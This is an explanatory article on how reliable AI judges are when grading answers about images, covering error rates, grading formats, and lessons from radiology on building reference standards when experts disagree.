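# How reliable automated judges are when grading image-grounded answers

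## What an automated judge does and why radiology is a useful comparison

An automated judge is an AI model that grades another model's answers. Vision-language models take in images and text and reply in text. Researchers and companies that build them use automated judges to grade answers about photographs, charts, documents and medical scans, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grades are used to compute benchmark scores, and they often serve as the reward in training. An answer is image-grounded when its correctness depends on what an image shows. To grade one, a judge needs either the image or someone else's description of it.

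In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave human annotators and a vision-language model the same instructions for grading two answers about a photograph of a park with a bench. The question was what the park is called. One answer correctly said that the photograph does not reveal the name, while the other invented a name and claimed it was inscribed on the bench. The annotators chose the first answer, but the model chose the second. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, however, it correctly replied that the name cannot be determined from the image.

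So the judge picked the answer with more information even though it had not missed anything in the picture. Zou and colleagues call this tendency informativeness bias and found it in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models of that generation. A model's score at answering questions about images therefore can't replace a test of its grading.

### From matching strings to asking a model

The older way of grading answers needs no judge. Visual question answering became a research task in 2015, and its usual metric checks whether the model's answer matches, character for character, the answers that people wrote for that question (ten of them, in one of the most widely used datasets). A reference answer is one accepted as correct for a question and supplied for comparison.

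String matching works tolerably when answers are single words from a familiar set, but badly when models write freely. In an example from *ReasonVQA* (2025), a model answers "a man" where the reference answer is "male", and even a looser test that searches for the answer inside the reference gives it zero. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that string matching marked "american" wrong when the reference was "usa". To measure how often such errors occur, they had people mark about 22,100 answers from several models. In 3,601 cases, or 16%, at least four of five people called the answer correct while string matching gave it little or no credit. The reverse happened in 379 cases.

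Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of these apparently wrongful rejections by hand into overlapping categories. In 34%, the question had several good answers (sticks in a skiing picture are for balance, pushing or skating). In 28%, the answer was more or less detailed than the reference, and in 21% it was a synonym. Only about 6% were due to word endings, spacing or order, so tidying up the strings would not have helped much. Statistical measures of sentence similarity did not solve the problem either, since "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" are nearly the same sentence. BERTScore, a popular measure of this kind, had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the human marks, against 0.60 for string matching.

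They addressed this by having a language model mark the answers. The prompt contains an instruction, eight worked examples, the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer. The model writes a short rationale and then a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt leaves out the image, and adding a written description of it made almost no difference overall in a trial with the open model Flan-T5. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the correlation with human marks rose to 0.69, but the model also made a new kind of mistake, such as accepting "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

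Plenty of grading in 2026 still follows this pattern. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), a small text-only model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, receives the question, the acceptable answers and the candidate answer, and must reply with the single word Correct or Incorrect. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) first uses string matching to accept any answer identical to the reference, which is harmless as long as the reference is right. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-3.6-27B then grade the remaining answers by majority vote.

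Judges that look at the image have been studied for less time. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that Zou and colleagues were still using two years later. It uses 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, covering captions, mathematics, charts, text in images and more. Six models wrote about 17,000 responses, and eleven models served as judges in three formats. In single-answer scoring, the judge gives one response a mark, here from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses or, in this test, declares a tie. In batch ranking, it puts several responses in order. Six of the authors marked the same material by hand.

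GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, performed best. It matched the human choice in 77% of pairs when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human scores, and its rankings had a normalised edit distance of 0.36 from the human rankings, where 0 means identical. Google's Gemini did worse on all three tasks, and the scores it gave tended to be around 4. Chen and colleagues saw "remarkable human-like discernment" in the pairwise results, which seems generous for 77% when random guessing would get 50%. The three figures are also on different scales, so they cannot by themselves show that pairwise comparison was the easier task. A follow-up does show this. Annotators reviewed GPT-4V's verdicts with a yes or no, and endorsed 79% of its pairwise choices, 70% of its scores and 62% of its rankings. These models are long out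 of date, so the figures are only of historical interest.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

A judge that gives correct-or-incorrect verdicts can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and an overall agreement figure doesn't show which error is more common. Judge sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, and judge specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects. Measuring either requires a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth for a set of cases. A reference standard is different from a reference answer, which the judge may read as an aid. The judge must not see the verdicts that make up the reference standard.

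In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both error rates for 14 judges that saw the image but no reference answer. Their main set held 180 answers by GPT-5.4 mini to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke invented detail. According to the datasets' labels, 84 answers were correct and 96 incorrect. The table below shows how three of the judges graded answers given without an explanation. The last column, derived from the other figures, is the accuracy someone would report for GPT-5.4 mini if they accepted the judge's grades.

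| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy reported for GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5% | 35.4% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 61.5% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.4% | 28.1% | 74% |

The true accuracy was 47%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same sensitivity, so the difference between 77% and 63% comes entirely from how many wrong answers each accepts. All three judges tend to make the opposite error from string matching, which rejected many correct answers and seldom accepted a wrong one.

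Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, so the same quantity can have different names. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell safe from unsafe responses to prompts with images, and reports recall for the unsafe class. This is the same as specificity when safe responses are the positive class. It was low here too. Given the image but no reference answer, Gemini 3 Flash identified 32% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe, and GPT-4o identified 34%.

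### Repeatability, agreement and correctness

An automated judge might be called reliable because it gives the same verdict every time, because it gives the verdict people would give, or because its verdict is right. These are different properties, and reports of "reliable" judges often establish only one of them.

Repeatability is the easiest to check. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with itself in 86% of repeated trials, while different judge models agreed with each other in 76%. A judge that reverses itself on a yes-or-no question must be wrong at least once, but good repeatability is only weak evidence that a judge is accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each marked 300 text responses three times. Both were highly repeatable, but even the better one, Qwen, had a correlation of only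 0.34 with the ratings of nine human annotators.

In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had judges look at frames from a simple grid-world simulation and decide whether the run succeeded, with the correct answer available from the simulator. GPT-5.4 got a perfect consistency score because it gave the same verdicts whether the frames came as one composite picture or as separate images, but it accepted only 6% of the runs that had succeeded. A judge can get a high consistency score by answering "failed" nearly every time. In the test by Cai and colleagues, the same model accepted 90% of correct answers and most of the wrong ones. The tasks and prompts were very different, which is why an error rate should be quoted for a judge on a particular task rather than for the model in general.

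Agreement with people is a stricter test. Noe and colleagues measured it with kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Their two judges scored 0.20 to 0.30 against the human labels when they had no reference answer and 0.45 to 0.55 when they had one. The two human annotators scored 0.68 against each other. Agreement among judges is not a substitute for agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a text-only study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, but they did not track the human consensus.

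Human annotators can also agree on a wrong grade. Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 answers by hand, each accepted by at least four of five annotators, and concluded that the annotators were mistaken in about 8% of them. A judge that correctly rejected those answers would have scored lower on agreement with the annotators. In a grid world, the simulator can settle such cases, but most photographs and many medical images have no equivalent reference.

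### What radiology offers, and where the comparison fails

Garland began studying how often radiologists make mistakes in the late 1940s. In a study published in 1959, he had an expert panel rate 5,000 chest radiographs. *Let us talk about mistakes* reports that readers disagreed with one another in 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in 21%. Radiologists learned to distinguish discrepancies from errors. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* defines a discrepancy as a disagreement between interpretations, and a diagnostic error as an interpretation that is wrong by an appropriate reference standard. Agreement and correctness are likewise separate for automated judges. Error rates also depend heavily on how one counts errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites averages of 3 to 5% in day-to-day work and about 30% in retrospective studies.

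The standard method in radiology is the reader study. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), of the Food and Drug Administration, define it in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* as a study in which readers such as radiologists interpret medical images for a specified clinical task and give an objective reading, for example a rating of how likely a condition is. Asking clinicians whether they like the software does not qualify. In the multi-reader multi-case design, several readers interpret many cases, and the analysis accounts for variation in both, so that the result can hold for other readers and patients. When a disease is rare, investigators often add extra diseased cases, which does not distort sensitivity or specificity provided the added cases are otherwise typical. Likewise, when the model being evaluated is usually right, a test of the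 judge needs extra wrong answers, because a handful is too few to estimate specificity.

Reader studies also measure how much qualified people disagree. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had board-certified radiologists check 1,100 chest radiographs for six findings. Agreement between individual readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no reliability, ranged from 0.18 for nodules to 0.51 for fractures and enlarged hearts. The researchers traced the disagreements to three sources. A reader may overlook a finding, see it but doubt that it is real or large enough to count, or be sure it is there but call it something else. People who grade answers about photographs can disagree in the same three ways.

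*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, September 2026) compared three radiologists and four models on mammograms from 179 women, using two kinds of reference standard. The study checked malignancy assessments against tissue analysis or long-term follow-up, but it checked breast density ratings only against the opinion of two other radiologists. On the four-category density scale, the three readers' accuracy was 37%, 59% and 68%, which measures how often they agreed with those two radiologists. An automated judge's "accuracy" against human labels is usually a measure of agreement too.

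The analogy has a serious weakness, because a radiologist reads the image while a judge grades text about it. In set-ups like the one in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, the judge is not given the image. The nearest equivalent in a hospital would be someone comparing two written reports without looking at the scans. Such a judge can be excellent at deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing, but any error in the reference answer will carry over into its grades.

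Showing the judge the image narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Ardakani and colleagues kept their radiologists from seeing one another's interpretations or the models' output, as a good reader study should. A judge cannot work under that rule because it has to grade another party's interpretation. The park bench example shows how that text can override an image the judge is able to read.

There is also no obvious population of automated judges to sample from. Three radiologists who trained separately can roughly represent others like them, but three models may have learned from much the same data. The judges in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* behaved as though they shared a pattern of their own. A majority vote among three models, as in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, may therefore reflect much less than three independent opinions.

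## Choosing what the judge sees and how it gives its verdict

Setting up an automated judge involves four decisions: whether to show it the image, whether to give it a reference answer, whether to have it grade answers one at a time or in pairs, and whether to ask for one overall grade or a verdict on each of several points. These decisions affect one another. A good reference answer supplies some of the information the judge would otherwise need from the image, and a list of points to check is often a reference answer split into parts.

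### The image and the reference answer

A judge that can't see the image can't detect an invented detail that the reference answer doesn't cover. Showing the judge the image lets it check such details, but it may read the image no better than the model it is grading.

Noe and colleagues tested the first two decisions together by having Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o grade the same 400 responses to risky prompts with the image, a reference answer, both, or neither. One prompt pairs an image of a train with the question "Should I jump in front of this?", so a judge with neither input has to work out from the response what "this" is. The table gives the share of unsafe responses that each judge caught and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that matched the human label.

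| Judge receives | Gemini 3 Flash: caught | Gemini 3 Flash: verdicts matching | GPT-4o: caught | GPT-4o: verdicts matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 45% | 24% | 37% |
| Image only | 32% | 58% | 34% | 45% |
| Reference only | 51% | 44% | 60% | 32% |
| Both | 48% | 56% | 70% | 30% |

The reference answer raised the catch rate much more than the image did. For Gemini, the image mainly reduced false alarms. With both the reference and the image, GPT-4o caught 70% of the unsafe responses, but seven in ten of the responses it called unsafe were safe according to the human labels. Noe and colleagues traced this to safe but curt responses, such as a bare "No", which GPT-4o marked down for differing from a more detailed reference. Gemini didn't do this. They conclude that the image helped in every setting, but on their summary measure GPT-4o with a reference scored 0.66 with or without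 the image.

Some benchmark builders give the judge a reference answer but withhold the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 522 questions about what a photograph or video implies but does not show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The judge, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, the reference answer, a short list of criteria and the candidate answer. It is told to treat the reference as true, so that it does not decide afresh what the picture shows. That seems right here, because Claude Opus 5 itself answered only 30.5% of the questions correctly, against 93.1% for people. If it graded from the image alone, it would usually grade against a wrong answer.

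When judges of this generation are given the reference answer, their verdicts hardly differ. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded the answers of five models, and each pair among these two and the original judge agreed on at least 96% of the answers, with kappa above 0.91. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, although GPT-5.6 Terra was stricter by 2.4 points on average. But all three had the same reference answers, so a wrong reference would mislead them all. Guo and colleagues guarded against that by requiring three reviewers to approve every question, which eliminated 85% of the original 3,466, but few projects have the resources for such a review.

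*VisionThink* (2025) also gives its judge only text, and asks for a 1 or a 0 instead of a graded score. It reports that text-only models judge more accurately than vision-language models in this role, hallucinate less and cost less. It also reports that a check of 1,000 cases found no misgraded answers. That result would put the true error rate below about 0.3%, but only for questions of the same kind and difficulty.

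An image can make a judge's verdicts worse when the task doesn't need it. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), judges including GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o labelled sentences as figurative or literal, first from the text alone and then with a picture of the intended meaning. If a judge took no information from the picture, about half of its label changes would be towards the pictured meaning. For six of the judges, fewer than 40% were, so the picture changed their labels without helping them identify the intended meaning. A judge may also ignore a relevant image, so Zou and colleagues measure how much accuracy a judge loses without it.

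### Single scores and pairwise comparisons

The most detailed comparison of grading formats is FOCUS, a benchmark made by inserting known errors into good answers. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (*Seeing Isn't Believing*, April 2026) took 600 image-prompt pairs from seven existing benchmarks, had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them and checked the answers by hand. Gemini then rewrote the answers to include subtle errors. One edit changed the strawberries on a table to raspberries, and another moved a cardboard tiger that juts into a supermarket aisle back behind the front row of cereal boxes. Others added a shopping bag that nobody in the picture is carrying, altered a percentage or reversed cause and effect.

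Human reviewers compared every altered answer with its original. They accepted 1,253 as containing an error that deserved a lower score and classed 473 as harmless changes, such as paraphrases. They threw out edits that were nonsensical or too obvious. A second part of the benchmark applies the same method to generated images, with 1,844 errors and 519 harmless edits, which brings the total to 4,089 edits.

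Four models served as judges at their highest reasoning setting. In single-answer scoring, the judge saw the image, the prompt and one answer, and gave a mark from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it saw the original and the altered answer together and could choose either one, call them equally good or call both unacceptable. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. In reference-guided scoring, the judge marked the altered answer using the original as a reference.

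The table shows the results for text answers with the simplest prompts. In each cell, the first number is for inserted errors (lower is better) and the second is for harmless edits (higher is better).

| Judge | Single score unchanged | Original not chosen in a pair | Perfect score with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% / 43% | 13% / 15% | 15% / 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% / 48% | 16% / 18% | 19% / 24% |
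| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% / 43% | 23% / 13% | 20% / 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41% / 50% | 14% / 14% | 22% / 26% |

Single scoring failed to penalise 32 to 44% of the errors, pairwise comparison missed 13 to 23% (12% with the best prompt), and reference-guided scoring missed 15 to 22%. Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is the most reliable format and single scoring the least. This fits an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that people agreed with more of GPT-4V's pairwise choices than of its scores. Miss rates were higher for generated images, at 46 to 55% for single scoring, 32 to 36% for pairwise comparison and 22 to 30% for scoring with a reference image.

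The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because the three miss rates count different events. With single scoring, a miss means both versions get the same score, and on a five-point scale, one wrong fruit in a long answer can easily leave a score of 4 unchanged. In a pairwise comparison, a miss means the judge doesn't pick the original as the sole winner. With a reference, a miss means the altered answer gets a perfect score, so a judge that deducts a point for any reason is credited with catching the error.

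The material also favours formats that show the judge both versions. The two texts are identical apart from the altered words, so the judge can compare them to find the disputed detail, then check only that detail against the image. Answers from two different models rarely match this closely.

The harmless edits are a bigger problem for the ranking. Although the prompt allowed ties, the pairwise judges picked a winner in 82 to 87% of these cases, and under the same counting rule that winner was the original. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original over a harmless edit 87% of the time but over a version with a real error only 77% of the time, so the errors can't have been the main reason for its choices.

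Single scoring has a milder form of the same problem. GPT-5.4 changed its score after 56% of the errors and 52% of the harmless edits, and with only 473 harmless edits, gaps of less than about five points could be chance. A good judge reacts to errors more often than to harmless edits. The widest gaps in that direction, 11 points for Gemini and 9 for Qwen, both come from single scoring, the format that Khan and colleagues rank last. They do note that it is the steadiest on harmless edits. The published counts ignore the size and direction of score changes, so the scores may separate errors from paraphrases better than these figures suggest. Even so, ranking formats by missed errors alone ignores how often judges react to harmless edits. The models tested date from early 2026, and newer judges may behave differently.

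In pairwise comparison, the verdict can also depend on the order of the options. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VisionQ* on a related task, where a judge picks the best of two to four images produced by competing computer-vision methods. They showed the options to six judges in every rotation. The most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the same image every time on only 65% of questions. The smallest judge did so on 20%, compared with 14% expected from random choice. Averaging over the orders changed accuracy by less than four points for any judge, so an accuracy figure would have hidden the instability. Running both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, and treating a reversal as a tie is an inexpensive precaution.

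The wording of a reference answer matters too, though less. When Khan and colleagues replaced the references with generated paraphrases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate on text answers rose from 15% to 19%, and Qwen3.5's from 22% to 23%. The judges had therefore probably caught some errors by noticing text that didn't match the reference. GPT-4o seems to have done the same kind of matching when it graded curt safe answers in the Japanese study, but with the opposite result. Providing several accepted answers of different lengths, as the older visual question answering datasets did, should reduce both problems.

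### More reasoning, and errors the judge names but does not penalise

More reasoning had mixed effects when Khan and colleagues reran their best single-answer and pairwise prompts at low, medium and high reasoning settings. It improved single-answer scoring of text. Single-answer scoring of generated images worked best at the medium setting, and pairwise comparison generally got worse with more reasoning for both text and images. The researchers had no access to the models' reasoning, so they could only speculate about why.

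One possible explanation comes from research on how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) prompted open models to reason at length before answering. The gains on mathematics were large. On one test, sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a vote raised the small model Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 35% to 64%. But on RealWorldQA, which mostly tests perception, step-by-step reasoning lowered the same model's score from 65% to 61%. The researchers found that a model attends to the image early in its reasoning and then increasingly works from its own text. A judge has little to gain from long reasoning when it is checking a visual detail, such as whether a car is red or blue.

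The newest models may be less prone to this. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 8 to 16 percentage points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, depending on the domain. Its accuracy fell from 64% to 50% on one type of question between two adjacent settings, but with only 50 such questions, that is a difference of seven answers. None of these results come from judging tasks, so a judge's reasoning setting is worth testing on the task at hand, and medium is a reasonable place to start.

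Judges usually write a justification as well as a verdict, and the two don't always match. Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check Gemini 3.1 Pro's justifications for any mention of a mistake. The judge sometimes described an error and then gave the altered answer the same score as the original, especially in single scoring. Counting those cases as catches improved the detection rate only slightly, because most of the missed errors don't appear in the justifications either.

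*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) found a similar split when GPT-4o judged 120 answers about scientific figures. GPT-4o was fairly good at naming the visible types of error that people named, but its overall scores averaged 15 points lower than theirs on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap ranged from 9 points for Gemma 3 27B to 26 for GPT-5.2, which is enough to reverse the order of two models, whereas a constant gap would do little harm to a ranking. GPT-4o ranked the four models in the same order as people did except for one swapped pair of neighbours, a rank correlation of 0.80.

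### Overall grades, axes and narrow checks

To make overall grades less vague, evaluators often give the judge a rubric that describes what each mark means, or have it mark axes such as relevance, visual grounding and completeness separately. In the FOCUS tests, a general rubric did not help single scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 48% of errors with the rubric and 42% without it. Axes looked much better, with miss rates of 25 to 33%.

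Part of that improvement comes from how missed errors are counted. Under the axes prompt, an error counts as missed only if the marks on all the relevant axes stay the same, so each extra axis adds another chance for a mark to change, and the same is true for harmless edits. With axes, GPT-5.4's marks stayed the same for 28.2% of errors and 28.4% of harmless edits. The axes made the judge more likely to change its marks after any edit, but no better at distinguishing errors from harmless edits.

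A judge's score on a named criterion also may not measure that criterion. Every question in *VisionQ* names a criterion, such as which output best preserves thin structures, and the answer key is the winner claimed in the source paper. When Vu and colleagues replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the six judges kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy. One output may often be best on every criterion, in which case a judge could ignore the criterion and lose little accuracy. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test pairs in which two criteria favour different outputs. Without that test, we can't rule out that a judge's scores on several criteria all reflect the same general impression.

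Narrow checks demand less of the judge, which only has to decide whether an answer meets a specific requirement. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o in this way for instructions that depend on the picture, such as describing a street scene while covering only the actions of pedestrians. Human reviewers accepted 90% of the violations of individual constraints that GPT-4o reported. That figure does not cover violations it missed, and the reviewers checked only negative samples, which the researchers had made by dropping constraints from the instruction or masking parts of the image. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave the same verdicts as GPT-4o 86% of the time.

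Work on generated images, which includes passes as well as failures, supports the same conclusion. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 365 pass-or-fail questions about images and agreed with people on 95%. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) compared judges with majority human votes on 5,924 checklist decisions, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 each agreed with the majority on 85%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Gemini's kappa of 0.64 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59% of the items.

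A narrow question doesn't help if the judge lacks the evidence to answer it. On 117 *GenOlympiad* questions that called for supporting evidence, the judge's agreement with people rose from 68% when it answered directly to 91% after a step that grounded its answer in evidence.

A checklist also misses any error that its criteria don't cover. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on their questions with the pictures removed, and it still passed 6.6% of them. Most of those passes were on questions with two possible answers, where the model chose one and made up details to support it. No criterion covered the made-up details, so they didn't count against it. FOCUS has a separate error category for invented details. Catching them with a checklist requires adding a check such as "mentions nothing that is absent from the image", which is no longer narrow.

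Guo and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so a judge's wrongful rejections add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 14% of perfect answers to questions with three criteria. Their benchmark largely avoids this problem because 71.5% of its questions have only one criterion.

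### Matching the format to the purpose

Anyone who wants to report a model's accuracy needs single-answer verdicts, even though they performed poorly in FOCUS. Pairwise verdicts don't measure accuracy, because both answers in a pair may be wrong. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each common purpose.

| Purpose | What to give the judge | Form of verdict | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
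| Report accuracy on questions with settled answers | Question and several accepted reference answers, no image | Correct or incorrect | Errors in the references carry over into the grades |
| Report accuracy where no reference answer exists | Image and question | Correct or incorrect, with any errors listed first | The judge accepts many wrong answers |
| Choose between two versions of a model | Image, question and both answers, in both orders | Winner or tie | The judge prefers one of two equally good answers |
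| Rank many models on one benchmark | Question, reference answer and criteria, with the same judge throughout | Met or unmet for each criterion | Scores from different judges are not comparable |
| Check whether answers follow explicit instructions | Image and one requirement at a time | Yes or no | Errors outside the list go unnoticed |
| Find out what kinds of mistake a model makes | Image, question and a list of error types | Errors named, with no overall score | The judge misjudges how serious an error is |

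## Building a reference standard when experts disagree

Testing an automated judge in any format requires a reference standard. The easiest way to build one is to have a single person grade each answer, but the result then depends on who that person is. Maurer, Brönnimann and Schroeder (2021), in *Time Requirement and Feasibility of a Systematic Quality Peer Review of Reporting*, had three radiologists check the same 150 radiology reports against the images. One found fault with 3.3% of the reports, while the other two averaged 11.7%. The same automated judge could look too harsh compared with the first radiologist and too lenient compared with the others.

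Even a careful grader's mistakes can badly distort a judge's measured performance. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the grader's only mistake is to reject four of those 80. The grader then marks 24 answers incorrect, including the four correct ones. A perfect judge would accept those four, so its measured specificity would be 20 out of 24, or 83%.

The choice of reference can change which model appears best. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest radiographs without the written reports, and label the reports without the images. The researchers scored a range of image classifiers against both sets of labels. The rankings differed between the two sets, and for some diseases the best model on one set did badly on the other. One reason is that the reports draw on the patient's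 history, which the image doesn't contain.

### Ranking the sources of truth

The table lists the usual sources from strongest to weakest.

| Source | Example in radiology | Example for questions about images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Tissue analysis, or a CT scan that confirms a finding on a radiograph | A simulator's record of the scene | Rarely available, and may go beyond what the image shows |
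| Adjudicated panel | Radiologists read separately, then discuss their disagreements | Graders do the same | A persuasive reader can mislead the others |
| Majority vote | The label that most of a panel chose | The verdict that most graders chose | Overrules a reader who noticed something the others missed |
| Single reader | One radiologist's report | One annotator's grade | One person's mistakes and strictness become the standard |

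Independent evidence needs care because it can establish facts that the image doesn't show. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, the readers first used CT to confirm an abnormality and then decided whether it was visible on the radiograph. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* leaves out lung nodules under 6 mm and trace amounts of fluid, which CT can show but a radiograph usually can't. In the earlier park example, a map might supply the park's name, but the correct answer would still be "the photograph does not reveal the name".

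The order of the middle two rows is only a default. A vote works as well as a discussion for some kinds of question, and a third way of combining readers' judgments works better than a vote for others.

### Two panels reading the same radiographs

Duggan and colleagues compared these methods on 1,100 chest radiographs. They divided nine radiologists into two groups. For each image, three radiologists from each group separately marked the six findings as present or absent. Each panel of three then discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing on a website for up to two rounds. The researchers settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote. The two panels never communicated, so the agreement between them indicates whether different experts would have produced the same reference standard.

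The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Under maximum sensitivity, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three readers marked it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Maximum sensitivity | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
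| Airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodules | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority voting improved on single readers for every finding, but two majority votes, each from three specialists, still often disagreed. Percent agreement would have hidden the extent of the disagreement. Most radiographs lack any given finding, so labels match on more than 70% of images even when alpha is about 0.3.

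No method was always best. Duggan and colleagues attribute this to the three causes of disagreement described earlier: a reader can miss a finding, set a different threshold for it, or classify it differently.

When readers make mistakes about fractures, they usually miss one that is there. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of noticing a subtle fracture. If their misses are independent, a majority of three will record it 65% of the time, while at least one of them will notice it 94% of the time. Once one reader pointed out a fracture, the others nearly always agreed, so discussion produced nearly the same results as the maximum sensitivity rule, which counts a fracture if any reader reports it. That rule works only when false alarms are rare. If each reader had a 5% chance of reporting a fracture that wasn't there, the panel's false alarm rate would be 14% under maximum sensitivity and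 under 1% with a majority vote.

A similar case arises when the question about a photograph is "How many people are there?" and only one grader has noticed a pair of feet behind a parked van. A vote would discard that observation, so the other graders should look again.

Readers see the same faint markings of oedema but disagree, mainly because they apply different thresholds for how much fluid counts. Duggan and colleagues tried to reduce this disagreement by counting only oedema that was at least moderate, but single readers still reached only 0.23. Discussion raised this to 0.44, which is still poor but was a larger improvement than for any other finding. Discussion can work well when someone brings a measurement. In one case, two of three readers had called a heart normal until the third measured its width against the width of the chest and convinced them. For photographs, a comparable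 question is "Is the car park full?" when three spaces are free. Graders who each apply their own idea of "full" will keep disagreeing, so the instructions should define the word before grading starts.

With airspace opacity, readers usually see the patch but disagree about what to call it. Maximum sensitivity performed worst because it accepts every label that any reader proposes, and discussion did no better than a vote. A blurred animal that could be a coyote or a dog poses the same problem. If knowing where the photograph was taken doesn't identify the animal, the fair solution may be to accept both answers or drop the question.

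Nodules combine all three problems, and agreement on them fell after discussion, partly because of definitions. Readers could "hedge" on nodules, and the analysis counted every hedge as "present", but the second panel hedged more often than the first. An "unsure" option can therefore create disagreement if nobody has decided what it means.

Before choosing a rule, it makes sense to sort a sample of disagreements by cause. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 47 cases in which two radiologists disagreed about images from two public datasets. In 40 cases, one radiologist agreed with the dataset's disease label, while the other found nothing or couldn't make out the disease. That pattern suggests missed findings or different thresholds, but two readings alone can't show which radiologist is right.

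### Experts grading other readings

Like the judge, the people who build its reference standard have to grade someone else's reading of an image. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) had 17 chest radiologists do this to build the REVEAL-CXR dataset. Language models had extracted lists of findings from the original reports on 1,000 radiographs. Three radiologists checked each list against its image and marked it "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree", without seeing one another's marks. They used "agree mostly" and "disagree" so inconsistently that the researchers merged the two.

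Kappa was 0.62 for the merged grades. It exceeded 0.7 for nine of the twelve individual findings but was only 0.48 for airspace opacity. These figures overstate agreement, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote. A radiologist could disagree with that majority only if both of the others voted the other way. If all three had voted by tossing coins, each would still have matched the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5.

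Airspace opacity was the most common finding in the finished dataset, so its 0.48 may reflect almost no real agreement. The inflation is smaller for rare findings. If readers marked a finding at random in a tenth of images, kappa would be about 0.27, so values above 0.7 still indicate real agreement, although the readers started from the same suggested list, which must have raised them. Working backwards from the 0.62 for overall grades gives a kappa of roughly 0.25 between two individual radiologists.

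Wei and colleagues kept only the 381 radiographs for which at least two radiologists had fully accepted the list, and chose 200 of them for the benchmark. This selection gives cleaner labels but removes many contested cases. A judge would probably look better on such a set than on ordinary answers.

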